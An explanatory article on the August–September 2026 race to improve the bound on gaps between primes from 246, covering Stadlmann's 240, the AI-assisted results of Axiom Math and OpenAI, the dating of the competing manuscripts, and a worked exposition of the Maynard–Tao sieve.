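# Stadlmann's prime gap record and the AI results that overtook it (August and September 2026)

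## What a bound on prime gaps says

A bound on prime gaps is a theorem that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring prime numbers are at most some fixed distance apart. From 2014 until the end of August 2026, the smallest proven distance was 246. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered it to 240. Within days, two companies lowered it further with the help of AI, Axiom Math to 212 and OpenAI to 186. The general press covered the dispute that followed. Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, placed OpenAI at the centre of "another controversy over machines tackling big math problems".

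A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. The primes begin 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, and the gap between two neighbours is their difference, so the first gaps are 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4. Every gap after the first is even, because every prime except 2 is odd. Gaps widen on average as the numbers grow. The average gap near a number N is about the natural logarithm of N, or roughly 230 for numbers of 100 digits and 2,300 for numbers of 1,000 digits. Close pairs still appear among large numbers, and the twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes, like 11 and 13 or 17 and 19, differ by exactly 2. The conjecture is usually dated to 1849, when the French mathematician Alphonse de Polignac proposed the stronger claim that every even number occurs infinitely often as a gap between neighbouring primes.

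Number theorists write H₁ for the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often. In symbols, it is the limit inferior of pₙ₊₁ − pₙ, where pₙ is the nth prime. The twin prime conjecture says that H₁ = 2. Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians have proved upper bounds on H₁, and a smaller bound is a stronger result.

The inequality H₁ ≤ 186 means that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 186, although most gaps between very large primes are far wider. At least one of the 93 even numbers from 2 to 186 must therefore occur as a gap infinitely often, but the bound doesn't show which one. It might be 2, 74 or 186. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* makes the same point about the older bound of 246. Every bound proved so far is compatible with there being only finitely many twin primes.

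### Patterns that can hold two primes

The proofs behind these bounds start from a fixed pattern of whole numbers, called a k-tuple when it has k entries, and shift it by adding the same whole number n to every entry. The pattern (0, 2), for instance, becomes n and n + 2, and the twin prime conjecture is that both are prime for infinitely many n.

For some patterns, the numbers n plus each entry can all be prime for only finitely many n. The entries of (0, 2, 4), for example, leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 when divided by 3, which covers every possible remainder. One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3, and the only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself. As MathWorld notes in its entry on prime constellations, the three numbers are all prime only for 3, 5 and 7.

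The same problem arises whenever the numbers in a pattern leave every possible remainder on division by some prime p. Every shifted copy then contains a multiple of p, so only finitely many copies can consist entirely of primes. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, explained this in *The prime tuples conjecture, sieve theory* (2013), a blog post on Zhang's breakthrough and the work that led up to it. To avoid this problem, mathematicians restrict themselves to admissible k-tuples, which are lists of k distinct whole numbers that, for every prime p, miss at least one remainder on division by p.

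The pattern (0, 2, 6) is admissible. All its entries are even, so none leaves remainder 1 on division by 2. On division by 3 they leave 0, 2 and 0, so remainder 1 is again missing. Primes from 5 upward need no check, because three numbers cannot cover five or more remainders. In general, Sutherland (2013) points out in *New bounds on gaps between primes* that a k-tuple automatically meets the condition for every prime larger than k, so testing admissibility is a short, finite job.

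A conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood implies that, for every admissible tuple, adding n to each entry gives only primes for infinitely many n. No one can yet prove this, even for tuples with two entries. A bound on H₁ requires much less. Suppose someone proved that at least two of the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6 are prime for infinitely many n. Those two primes would differ by 2, 4 or 6. Since n could be arbitrarily large, there would be infinitely many such pairs, so H₁ would be at most 6.

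The same reasoning applies to k entries. Two primes among n + h₁, …, n + hₖ differ by at most hₖ − h₁, the tuple's diameter. If another prime lies between them, the neighbouring primes are even closer. So H₁ is at most the diameter. The proof does not show which two entries are prime, and a pattern of 40 numbers has 780 possible pairs, so the theorem does not determine which gap recurs.

Proofs that two entries are prime use sieve theory, which assigns each n a weight that favours those with many primes nearby. Such a proof typically works for every admissible k-tuple at once, so one can then pick the shortest. *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, the Axiom Math paper by Charton, Hong and colleagues, uses H(k) for the diameter of the shortest admissible k-tuple. If every admissible k-tuple contains two primes infinitely often, then H₁ ≤ H(k).

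The tuple for the bound of 186 has 40 entries. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* lists them all, from 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 up to 180, 182, 186, so a reader can check the tuple by hand. No entry is odd, none leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and none leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5. The check only needs to go up to 37, the largest prime below 40.

### The table of possible records

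Sequence *A008407* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the shortest diameters. The rows below are those relevant to 2026. Two of them belong to results outside the main sequence of events. Shiva Kintali obtained 236 by directing several AI systems. The bound of 182 comes from *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote when prompted by the mathematician Romyar Sharifi.

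| Entries in the tuple (k) | Shortest diameter, and so the bound on H₁ | Who announced that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 246 | Polymath8b (2014) |
| 49 | 240 | Stadlmann |
| 48 | 236 | Kintali |
| 45 | 212 | Charton and colleagues |
| 40 | 186 | OpenAI |
| 39 | 182 | GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Sharifi |

A proof of this type that improves on 246 must give a bound of 240 or less, because reducing the tuple from 50 entries to 49 lowers the bound directly to 240. This is why Stadlmann calls 240 "the smallest possible improvement", even though the statement H₁ ≤ 244 would make sense.

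The bound also falls unevenly as entries are removed. Going from 48 entries to 47 would lower it by 10, from 236 to 226, whereas going from 41 to 40 lowers it by only 2, from 188 to 186. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher and statistician who worked on the problem with GPT-6 Astra, told the journalist Han Yangmei (韩扬眉, 2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, that reaching 188 went fairly smoothly and that the final 2 took the most work. The number of entries is probably a fairer measure of progress than the bound itself. Stadlmann removed one entry, Axiom Math's proof uses four fewer than hers, and OpenAI's uses five fewer than Axiom Math's.

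### From 70 million to 246

Before 2013 nobody could show that H₁ was finite. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had come closest, proving that gaps smaller than any given fraction of the average gap keep occurring. But the average grows without limit, so this gave no fixed bound. They could get a fixed bound, 16, only by assuming the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, an unproved statement about how evenly primes spread over the possible remainders. The Polymath8 project's log of advances, *Bounded gaps between primes*, dates that conditional result to August 2005. It used tuples of six entries, for which the table of shortest diameters gives 16.

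Yitang Zhang removed the assumption. His theorem appears in the log under 14 May 2013, with k = 3,500,000 and a bound of 70 million. The first 3.5 million primes above 3.5 million form an admissible tuple of that length. None of them is divisible by a prime up to k, so none leaves remainder 0 modulo such a prime, and k numbers are too few to cover every remainder modulo a larger prime. Zhang's estimate of the diameter was larger than necessary. Two weeks later Timothy Trudgian used this tuple to lower the bound to 59,874,594 without changing the hard part of the proof.

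Mathematicians could thus lower the record by reducing k or by finding a narrower tuple for the same k. Tao proposed an open online collaboration in June 2013, and participants in the resulting project, Polymath8a, worked on both. They reduced k to 632 and the bound to 4,680.

Then James Maynard's *Small gaps between primes*, posted on 19 November 2013, introduced new sieve weights that needed only 105 entries and gave H₁ ≤ 600. Tao had independently found the same kind of sieve, with a slightly weaker result. Maynard's proof was also simpler in one respect, because it relied on the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, the standard estimate of how evenly primes spread over remainders, instead of Zhang's newer and more difficult estimates.

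The Polymath8 project had already marked its diameters for tuples of 110 or fewer entries as the shortest possible, so any further gain had to come from reducing k, the number of entries. Polymath8b, the second phase of the collaboration, refined Maynard's method until it worked with 50 entries. This brought the bound down to 246 in 2014, and it stayed there for twelve years.

The bottom of the table shows how far 186 is from the goal. Assuming the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, Maynard proved H₁ ≤ 12, the diameter for five entries. Under a generalised form of the conjecture, Polymath8b proved H₁ ≤ 6, the diameter for three entries, which is the case of two primes in (0, 2, 6) described above. The twin prime conjecture is the row for k = 2. Sieve methods run into the parity problem there, which is that they have trouble telling numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an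 even number. In the interview with Han, Su called this a structural difficulty that finer numerical optimisation cannot be expected to remove.

### The opposite problem: how long gaps can be

AI systems set records in 2026 on another question about prime gaps, which is how long they can get. The two questions are easy to confuse. Gaps can be arbitrarily long. If m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m, then m! + 2 is divisible by 2, m! + 3 by 3, and so on up to m! + m, so none of these numbers is prime. But m! is enormous, and long prime-free stretches appear much earlier. The research problem is how quickly G(X), the largest gap between consecutive primes up to X, must grow with X. A record is a lower bound on G(X), so a larger one is better.

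The method for finding long gaps roughly reverses the idea of admissibility. An admissible pattern, used for short gaps, leaves some remainder free for every prime, so that primes have room to appear. For long gaps, one picks a remainder for each small prime and strikes out all numbers that leave it, aiming to strike out an entire stretch. *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (Freiberg, 2026) sets out the general method, but the numbers 1 to 5 give a small example. Choosing remainder 1 on division by 2 strikes out 1, 3 and 5, remainder 2 on division by 3 strikes out 2 and 5, and remainder 4 on division by 5 strikes out 4, so no numbers are left. The Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one number satisfy a separate remainder condition for each prime, then supplies an N for which N + 1 to N + 5 are all multiples of 2, 3 or 5. One such N is 31, and none of the numbers from 32 to 36 is prime.

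The records in this problem are formulas. Write log₂ X for the logarithm of log X, log₃ X for the logarithm of that, and so on. In 1938 Robert Rankin proved that, for all large X, G(X) is at least a constant times

(log X)(log₂ X)(log₄ X) / (log₃ X)².

For more than seventy years mathematicians improved only the constant. Paul Erdős offered $10,000 for settling whether it could be made arbitrarily large. Maynard showed that it could, as did Kevin Ford, Ben Green, Sergei Konyagin and Tao independently. The five then jointly improved the bound by a factor of log₃ X. *Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function* (Freiberg, 2026) records two further advances in 2026. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reached (log X)(log₂ X) / (log₄ X), up to a constant. GPT-6 Astra then reached Rankin's expression multiplied by log₂ X. This factor grows without limit but very slowly, and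 is about 5.4 when X has 100 digits.

OpenAI published that last result as *Improved long gaps between primes*, a title one word away from that of its short-gap paper, and credited both proofs to the same model, so the two are easy to confuse. A headline in the German magazine *Spektrum*, which said that an AI model had found the largest gaps between primes, could add to the confusion. The story was about GPT-5.6 Sol and the growth of G(X), not H₁. A single number such as 186 or 240 always belongs to the short-gap problem, because a long-gap record of this kind depends on X.

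## The order of events from the first rumour to 186

Seven claims to have improved on 246 are dated between 30 August and 4 September 2026. Some of these dates were printed on manuscripts by their authors, who can choose any date, while others are the days on which a preprint server received the manuscripts. Neither kind of date shows when somebody found the proof. OpenAI's paper has the earliest date, but it became public after Stadlmann's and Axiom Math's. MathWorld, whose table covers five of the seven claims, therefore warns that its dates identify documents and do not settle who announced first.

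### The rumour of 22 August

The earliest dated trace of any of these results is a post on Mathstodon, a server for mathematicians on the social network Mastodon. On 22 August, at 10:31 UTC, the user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that an AI company had lowered the bound "significantly". The company was allegedly "sitting on the release to time for maximum marketing impact", perhaps until it had a new model to launch. theHigherGeometer did not name the company or give the new bound.

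The time stamp on the post shows that the rumour was going around nine days before Stadlmann's paper appeared. The post is only hearsay about the result itself, but the rumour described a rather specific combination of events, and twelve days later OpenAI did announce a much lower bound on the day it launched a new model. So OpenAI probably had some improvement on 246 by 22 August. It may not have been 186 yet, because by Su's account the work reached 188 first.

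### Stadlmann's preprint of 31 August

Julia Stadlmann works at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where her staff page lists her as J.L. Doob Research Assistant Professor. She came to Illinois after a doctorate at Oxford, supervised by James Maynard, and a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Press reports disagree about where she works. Kowal (2026) correctly placed her at Illinois in *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni*, an article for the Polish technology site CHIP, but *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), called her an Oxford mathematician. The mistake may have come from an older University of Oxford profile, *Julia Stadlmann*, which describes her as a fourth-year doctoral student.

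The date of Stadlmann's paper is the firmest in the sequence because it comes from arXiv, the server where mathematicians post preprints, and not from her. It is less certain when she found the proof. According to Kowal, Stadlmann spent about two years combining other mathematicians' techniques and lowered the bound to 240 in the summer of 2026. Kowal adds that Stadlmann released the result at the end of August partly because her side had heard that OpenAI might be working on something similar. These details are second-hand, and the only source Kowal lists is OpenAI's mathematics paper, which is unlikely to contain them. Kowal's article may draw on Mackenzie's, which *Science News* had published two days earlier under a very similar headline.

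Stadlmann's text supports the part about haste. She writes that she settled for a modest improvement "due to limited resources and limited time", and near the end she repeats that she had developed more general results to prove better bounds. She also promises to upload her code once she has time to add comments. Small errors in the paper also suggest hurry. She gives the maximum degree of the polynomials she used as 21 in the introduction but 19 in a later section, and she opens the last section by announcing the conclusion of the proof of 246 instead of 240. All this is consistent with OpenAI being the reason for the hurry, but doesn't confirm it.

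Stadlmann's University of Oxford profile lists a September 2023 paper of hers on primes in arithmetic progressions, meaning primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. She adapted estimates from that paper to reach 240, and OpenAI also used them to reach 186.

Some colleagues also knew about the project before it was public. In her acknowledgements, Stadlmann thanks Maynard, Kannan Soundararajan, Kevin Ford and Jesse Thorner for conversations "during different stages of this project". Thorner also co-wrote Axiom Math's nine-author paper. The acknowledgement doesn't show what any of the four knew about the final bound, or when they learned it.

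### The date on OpenAI's paper

The first page of OpenAI's paper on 186 carries the date 30 August 2026, one day before Stadlmann's posting and four days before OpenAI released the paper. MathWorld gives the same date, but its entry is not independent evidence because it takes the date from the paper.

OpenAI's reference list makes the date more believable. It cites Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* by title and marks it "Forthcoming", whereas someone writing after 31 August could have cited the preprint. The introduction also describes her proof of 240 as "independent concurrent work". If OpenAI wrote these passages by 30 August, it knew the title and the bound of her paper before she had published either.

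The printed date still gives little indication of when GPT-6 Astra found the proof. Thirty-nine pages of analytic number theory, a partial formalisation in Lean and a separate numerical certificate take time to prepare, even for a company with AI systems to do the writing. If the date is accurate, OpenAI had the result by that day at the latest.

### Two claims in the first days of September

Two more manuscripts came between Stadlmann's preprint and the companies' announcements, though most accounts leave them out. Shiva Kintali claimed the better bound of the two, 236, in a paper dated 1 September and posted on Kintali's own website. MathWorld reports that Kintali developed the proof using Claude, ChatGPT and two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that Kintali checked the programs, which were written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

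The other manuscript, dated 2 September, is by H. Zhang, who is not the Yitang Zhang of the 2013 breakthrough. It gives a bound of 240, the same as Stadlmann's, and attributes the proof to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra.

If Kintali posted the paper online on the date printed on it, 240 was the lowest public bound for about one day. This relies on Kintali's own dating, because a personal website has no independent record of when a paper was posted.

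### 3 September

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematical research, went first. In *Primes*, a blog post on an earlier theorem, the company says it aims to build an AI that can act as "a true thought partner" to mathematicians. Its main system, AxiomProver, writes proofs in Lean, and the company has also applied it to the older results on prime gaps. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and Charton, describes how the staff first broke the argument into a map of definitions and lemmas, each with a list of the results it depends on. AxiomProver then produced the Lean proofs, and the staff reviewed and organised the code.

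The paper on 212 is marked "Preliminary Draft: September 3, 2026". Its co-authors include the number theorist Ken Ono, whom 凤凰网 identifies as a professor at the University of Virginia. Ono called 3 September the craziest day in the history of number theory. Charton and colleagues write that the analytic ideas behind their theorem came from Stadlmann and that they optimised her method with large-scale numerical experiments on a computing cluster.

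Axiom Math held the record for a few hours. According to 凤凰网, it announced 212 in the morning, and OpenAI published its paper and a repository of code on GitHub later that day. The portal also quotes a message in which Tony Feng, a mathematician at Berkeley, told the Axiom Math team that their claim to a world record might no longer be accurate, since OpenAI had just posted a proof of 186. Feng's message supports this order of events because it refers to a claim Axiom Math had already made.

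OpenAI presented the result in *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model. The company wrote that it was sharing two further results on prime gaps "today", the short-gap bound and the long-gap theorem. In a footnote to the first, it wrote that Stadlmann had "recently" reached 240 and then gave 186, without mentioning 212. OpenAI may have written the footnote before Axiom Math's announcement, or it may just have kept the history short. The footnote says only that Astra "helped establish" the bound, whereas the paper's abstract credits Astra with the proof outright.

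Both announcements were out by 20:52 UTC (1:52 p.m. in California), the time of a second Mathstodon post. In it, theHigherGeometer wrote that the big AI company had reduced the bound to 186, "as rumoured", and that another lab had reached 212 from Stadlmann's work. Terence Tao had already commented on the episode by then.

Tao's comment referred to a third company, which theHigherGeometer could not identify. Users of other forums guessed that it was Anthropic, the developer of Claude, based only on activity they had seen on X. The comment also leaves a small doubt about which company the rumour of 22 August concerned, since the third company may have had its own result.

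### The manuscripts of 4 September

OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and the model was credited with a smaller bound a day later. Romyar Sharifi's page at UCLA lists *Prime gaps at most 182* and an expository version, *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (2026), both dated 4 September. The dates on the manuscripts don't show whether Sharifi started prompting Astra on 3 September or had access earlier.

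Zhao Song and Song Yue (2026) claimed a bound of 236 in a paper separate from Kintali's. The Cryptology ePrint Archive, a preprint server for cryptography research, received the paper on 4 September, when the bound was already out of date, and approved it on 9 September. The history of the problem in their abstract stops at Stadlmann's 240, so they had probably finished writing before they heard of 212 or 186.

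### What "three days" measures

凤凰网 wrote that humans took 12 years to get from 246 to 240, while AI took only three days to get from 240 to 186. Kowal also wrote that Stadlmann's achievement had lasted just three days. Both three-day counts run from 31 August to 3 September, the time between two publications. The table separates these publication dates from the other dates.

| Claim | Found | Date of the manuscript | Made public |
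|---|---|---|---|
| 240, Stadlmann | Summer 2026, according to Kowal | 31 August | 31 August |
| 236, Kintali | Unknown | 1 September | 1 September or later |
| 240, H. Zhang | Unknown | 2 September | 2 September or later |
| 212, Charton and colleagues | By 3 September | 3 September | 3 September |
| 186, OpenAI | Perhaps by 22 August | 30 August | 3 September |
| 182, Astra and Sharifi | By 4 September | 4 September | 4 September or later |
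| 236, Song and Yue | By 4 September | 4 September | 9 September |

If the date on OpenAI's paper is right, the proof of 186 was already written when Stadlmann posted 240. In that case AI was ahead before her record was public, rather than overtaking her three days later. The interval between the two publications does not show how long Astra had worked on the problem. The publicity made the timing even less clear, since 凤凰网 quotes Su as saying that "tonight" he had watched the model push the bound from 246 to 186, which sounds as if the model made the discovery on the evening of the launch.

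The 12 years are the age of the old record, and they are an equally misleading measure of human effort. If Kowal's account is correct, Stadlmann worked on the problem for about two of those years, and she was presumably also doing other research for most of that time.

Axiom Math's team started from Stadlmann's preprint and had a draft ready three days after she posted it. But Thorner had discussed the project with her beforehand, so at least one member of the team may have known something of the approach before 31 August.

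Stadlmann posted the bound of 240 on 31 August. It can be mistaken for a September result because both companies made their announcements that month and most of the press coverage followed them. It is unclear whether she found her proof before OpenAI had any improvement, because "summer" and a rumour from 22 August are too vague to put in order.

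## How a sieve proves that two primes lie close together

Every bound on H₁ from Zhang's 70 million to Stadlmann's 240 uses the GPY method, developed by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım. Maynard and Tao later improved its weights. The method shows that a certain weighted average is greater than 1, which would be impossible if there were only finitely many close pairs of primes. It does not locate any particular pair.

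### A weighted average greater than 1

Fix an admissible tuple h₁, …, hₖ and a large number x. For each whole number n from x to 2x, let P(n) be the number of primes among n + h₁, …, n + hₖ. Give each n a weight w(n), which can be any number that isn't negative, and add up

S = Σ w(n) × (P(n) − 1)

over all n from x to 2x. If none of the k numbers is prime, the bracket is −1. If exactly one is prime, the bracket is 0. Only an n with at least two primes near it can add a positive amount to S. So if S is positive, there must be at least one such n, and if S is positive for every large x, there are infinitely many.

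The tuple (0, 2, 6), with x = 20 and invented weights, gives an example small enough to check by hand. An even n gets weight 0. An odd n gets weight 3 if none of n, n + 2 and n + 6 is a multiple of 3, and weight 1 otherwise.

| n | Primes among n, n + 2, n + 6 | Bracket | Weight | Total added to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 even numbers from 20 to 40 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 23, 29, 35 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
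| 31, 37 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 21, 25, 27, 39 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 33 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The total is 10, so some n in the range must have two primes near it. If every n had weight 1, the even numbers would contribute −11 and the total would be −7. The pairs of primes exist whatever the weights are, but the sum proves this only if the weights make it positive.

S is positive exactly when the weighted prime count, Σ w(n)P(n), is larger than the total weight, Σ w(n). This is the same as the weighted average of P(n) being greater than 1. In the example, that average is 26/16, or about 1.6, with the invented weights and 14/21, or about 0.7, with equal weights.

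Two things make the real problem much harder. Primes are scarcer among large numbers, so near a number of 100 digits a tuple of 50 entries contains only about 0.2 primes on average, and this average shrinks towards zero as x grows. The weights have to raise it above 1 for every large x. The example also relied on a list of primes, which nobody can produce for arbitrarily large x, so a proof needs weights that make it possible to estimate S without one.

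### Weights built from small divisors

Sieve theory uses weights that depend only on the small divisors of the numbers n + hᵢ. A weight of 1 for every n with two primes near it and 0 for all others would be ideal, but proving that S is positive would then require already knowing that such n exist.

The basic ingredient is a sum over the divisors d of a single number m,

Σ μ(d) F(log d / log x).

Here μ is the Möbius function: μ(d) is 1 if d is a product of an even number of different primes (or if d = 1), −1 if that number is odd, and 0 if the square of a prime divides d. F is a smooth function that is zero beyond a certain point, so divisors above some limit R do not count. If m is a prime larger than R, its only divisor up to R is 1 and the sum is F(0). If m is twice such a prime, the divisor 2 adds −F(log 2 / log x). For large x this almost cancels F(0), because log 2 / log x is close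 to zero. Other small prime factors have a similar effect. *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (Polymath, 2014), which proved the bound of 246, describes the sum as a smoothed-out test for numbers that are "almost prime", meaning they have no small prime factors.

Such a sum can be negative, so the weight is the square of a sum of this type, an idea that goes back to the number theorist Atle Selberg. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım multiplied all the numbers n + hᵢ together and used the divisors d of the product, with coefficients that depended only on the size of d. Maynard and Tao took a separate divisor for each number in the tuple:

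w(n) = ( Σ λ(d₁, …, dₖ) )².

The sum runs over all d₁, …, dₖ such that each dᵢ divides n + hᵢ and the product d₁ ⋯ dₖ is at most R. The coefficient λ can depend on each divisor individually. Maynard attributes the whole improvement to this extra freedom. He notes that Selberg had suggested similar weights for the twin prime problem, and that Goldston and Yıldırım had tried them with a much tighter limit on each divisor.

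The proofs also restrict n to numbers that leave one particular remainder when divided by a product of very small primes. The remainder is one for which none of these primes divides any n + hᵢ, and such a remainder exists because the tuple is admissible.

### Why the primes must be spread evenly

To evaluate the total weight and the weighted prime count, one multiplies out the square. Each term involves two lists of divisors, d₁, …, dₖ and e₁, …, eₖ, and counts the n for which both dᵢ and eᵢ divide n + hᵢ for every i. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these conditions mean that n leaves one particular remainder when divided by a single modulus q. Since each list has a product of at most R, q can be about as large as R².

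Calculating the total weight only requires counting the whole numbers between x and 2x that leave a given remainder when divided by q. There are x/q of them, with an error of at most 1. The weighted prime count depends on how many primes leave a given remainder, and calculating it is the only step in the proof that needs deep information about primes.

When q = 10, the remainder is the last digit. Every prime other than 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. There are 25 primes up to 100, so an equal split would put 25/4, or 6.25, in each class. The actual numbers are 5, 7, 6 and 5. In general, π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and π(x; q, a) is the number of those that leave remainder a when divided by q. The equal share is π(x)/φ(q), where φ(q) is the number of permitted remainders, those that share no factor with q other than 1.

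For a fixed q the shares even out as x grows. But S involves all moduli up to about R², and that limit grows with x. What saves the argument is that the errors for the different moduli are added together, so they need only be small in total. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem provides this. In words, if one takes the worst error for each modulus up to just below the square root of x and adds them all up, the total is much smaller than the number of primes. As a formula, in the version that Evan Chen and colleagues use in their blueprint for Axiom Math's Lean proofs of the older bounds, for any fixed A > 0 and any ε between 0 and 1/2 there is a constant C such that

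Σ max |π(x; q, a) − π(x)/φ(q)| ≤ C x / (log x)^A.

The sum runs over all q up to x^(1/2 − ε), and the maximum is taken over the permitted remainders a. Since π(x) is roughly x / log x, taking a large A makes the total error negligible by comparison. If x has 100 digits, the moduli q can have nearly 50 digits.

The primes have level of distribution θ if an estimate of this kind holds for q up to x^θ. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, in *The Path to Recent Progress on Small Gaps Between Primes*, call this the deepest knowledge about primes that their method uses. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem shows that the primes have level of distribution θ for every θ below 1/2. Because q can reach R², the weights can then use divisors only up to a limit R of about x^(1/4).

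A higher level would allow larger divisors and so better weights. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is that every θ below 1 works. This is essentially the strongest estimate possible, because John Friedlander and Andrew Granville showed that the estimate fails if q can go up to x divided by a fixed power of log x. With the original GPY weights, any θ above 1/2 would have given a finite bound on H₁. Zhang's breakthrough was to prove a weakened form of the estimate with θ above 1/2.

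The generalized Riemann hypothesis does not by itself lower the bound on H₁, because it does not raise the level of distribution above 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions in November 2026 with the company's model Claude, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The zeros of these functions control how primes spread over remainders, and the hypothesis limits the error for each modulus to about √x, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding these errors for all moduli up to Q gives about Q√x, which is smaller than x only if Q stays slightly below √x. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already covered that range, although the new theorem is stronger for single moduli.

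### A ratio of integrals

Once the error terms are under control, the problem no longer involves primes. Replace each divisor dᵢ by tᵢ = log dᵢ / log R, which lies between 0 and 1. The condition that d₁ ⋯ dₖ is at most R becomes t₁ + … + tₖ ≤ 1. For k = 2 this region is a triangle, and for larger k it is the higher-dimensional version, a simplex. Maynard builds the coefficients λ from a function F on the simplex, and for large x the weighted average of P(n) approaches

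(θ/2) × (J₁(F) + … + Jₖ(F)) / I(F).

I(F) is the integral of F² over the simplex and comes from the total weight. Jᵢ(F) is calculated by integrating F over tᵢ, squaring the result, and integrating that over the remaining variables. It comes from the cases in which n + hᵢ is prime. A prime larger than R has no divisor up to R except 1, so dᵢ must be 1 and only the other variables remain.

Let Mₖ be the largest value that the ratio of integrals can approach over all choices of F. The average can exceed 1 if (θ/2)Mₖ > 1, that is, if Mₖ > 2/θ. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows any θ below 1/2, so the condition becomes Mₖ > 4. Any k that satisfies it gives a bound on H₁.

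The simplest choice is F = 1 everywhere on the simplex. For k = 2, the triangle has area 1/2, so I = 1/2. Integrating F over one variable gives 1 − t, and the integral of (1 − t)² from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so J₁ and J₂ are both 1/3. The ratio is therefore 4/3, which is close to the best possible value for k = 2, calculated by Polymath as 1.38593. For general k, the constant function gives a ratio of 2k/(k + 1), which stays below 2 however long the tuple is.

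The weights of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım correspond to functions that depend only on the sum t₁ + … + tₖ. Their ratio is much better for large k, but it always stays below 4, so the original method only just failed to prove a finite bound from the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. Maynard's more general functions have no such limit, because Mₖ grows roughly like log k. Mₖ must therefore exceed 4 for some k, and the remaining task is to find a small one. Maynard found a function that shows M₁₀₅ > 4, which gave the bound of 600.

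To find a good F by computer, one writes it as a combination of fixed symmetric polynomials with unknown coefficients. I(F) and the sum of the Jᵢ(F) are then quadratic expressions in those coefficients, so the largest ratio for that set of polynomials is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The entries of the matrix are exact fractions because there is an explicit formula for integrating such polynomials over the simplex. Polymath found the best coefficients approximately, rounded them to fractions, and then verified in exact arithmetic that the ratio was above 4. The rounding can make F slightly worse than the best possible choice, but the proof is still valid because the final check is exact. The computation took under an hour and showed that M₅₄ > 4.00238, which is enough for H₁ ≤ 270.

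### Why the bound stopped at 246

Better functions can't lower k indefinitely, because Polymath also proved that

Mₖ ≤ (k/(k − 1)) log k.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For each i, define

Gᵢ = ((k − 1)/log k) × 1/(1 − t₁ − … − tₖ + k tᵢ).

The integral of Gᵢ over tᵢ is 1, so the inequality shows that the square of the integral of F over tᵢ is at most the integral of F²/Gᵢ. The reciprocals 1/G₁, …, 1/Gₖ add up to (k/(k − 1)) log k at every point of the simplex. Adding the bounds for all i therefore shows that the sum of the Jᵢ(F) is at most (k/(k − 1)) log k times I(F) for every F.

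For k = 50, the limit is (50/49) ln 50, or about 3.992. This is just below 4, so no function on the simplex can prove a bound with 50 entries. For k = 51, the limit is about 4.010, so 51 is the smallest number of entries that could work, and the corresponding bound on H₁ would be 252. Polymath's numerical results show that the limit is fairly sharp.

| Entries (k) | Largest ratio Polymath found | Upper limit on Mₖ |
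|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.84540 | 1.84840 |
| 5 | 2.00714 | 2.01180 |
| 50 | 3.93586 | 3.99187 |
| 53 | 3.98621 | 4.04665 |
| 54 | 4.00238 | 4.06425 |

To get down to 50, Polymath enlarged the support of F, the region where F may be non-zero. The two quantities in S restrict the support differently. The weighted prime count needs moduli below about √x, the limit of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. The total weight involves only whole numbers, so one can evaluate it for moduli up to nearly x, and F could extend well beyond the simplex if this were the only restriction.

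Suppose F can be non-zero wherever t₁ + … + tₖ ≤ 1 + ε. Some terms of the weighted prime count then have moduli too large for the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. For the primes at n + hᵢ, split the sum inside the square into two parts. Let a contain the terms in which the other k − 1 variables add up to less than 1 − ε, and let b contain the rest. The square is a² + 2ab + b². In a² and 2ab, at least one of the two lists of divisors is short enough to compensate for the other, so the modulus stays below about √x and the theorem applies. In b² both lists can be long, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Polymath dropped b², since it can't be negative and proving that S is positive requires only a lower bound for the prime count.

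However, each Jᵢ now covers only the region where the other variables add up to at most 1 − ε, so part of F's larger region no longer counts towards the primes. For k = 50 and ε = 1/25, the gain was larger than the loss, and the ratio rose above 4.0043, which gave the bound of 246. Chen and colleagues treat Maynard's bound and Polymath's as two cases of one theorem, with ε = 0 and k = 105 for Maynard's and ε = 1/25 and k = 50 for Polymath's.

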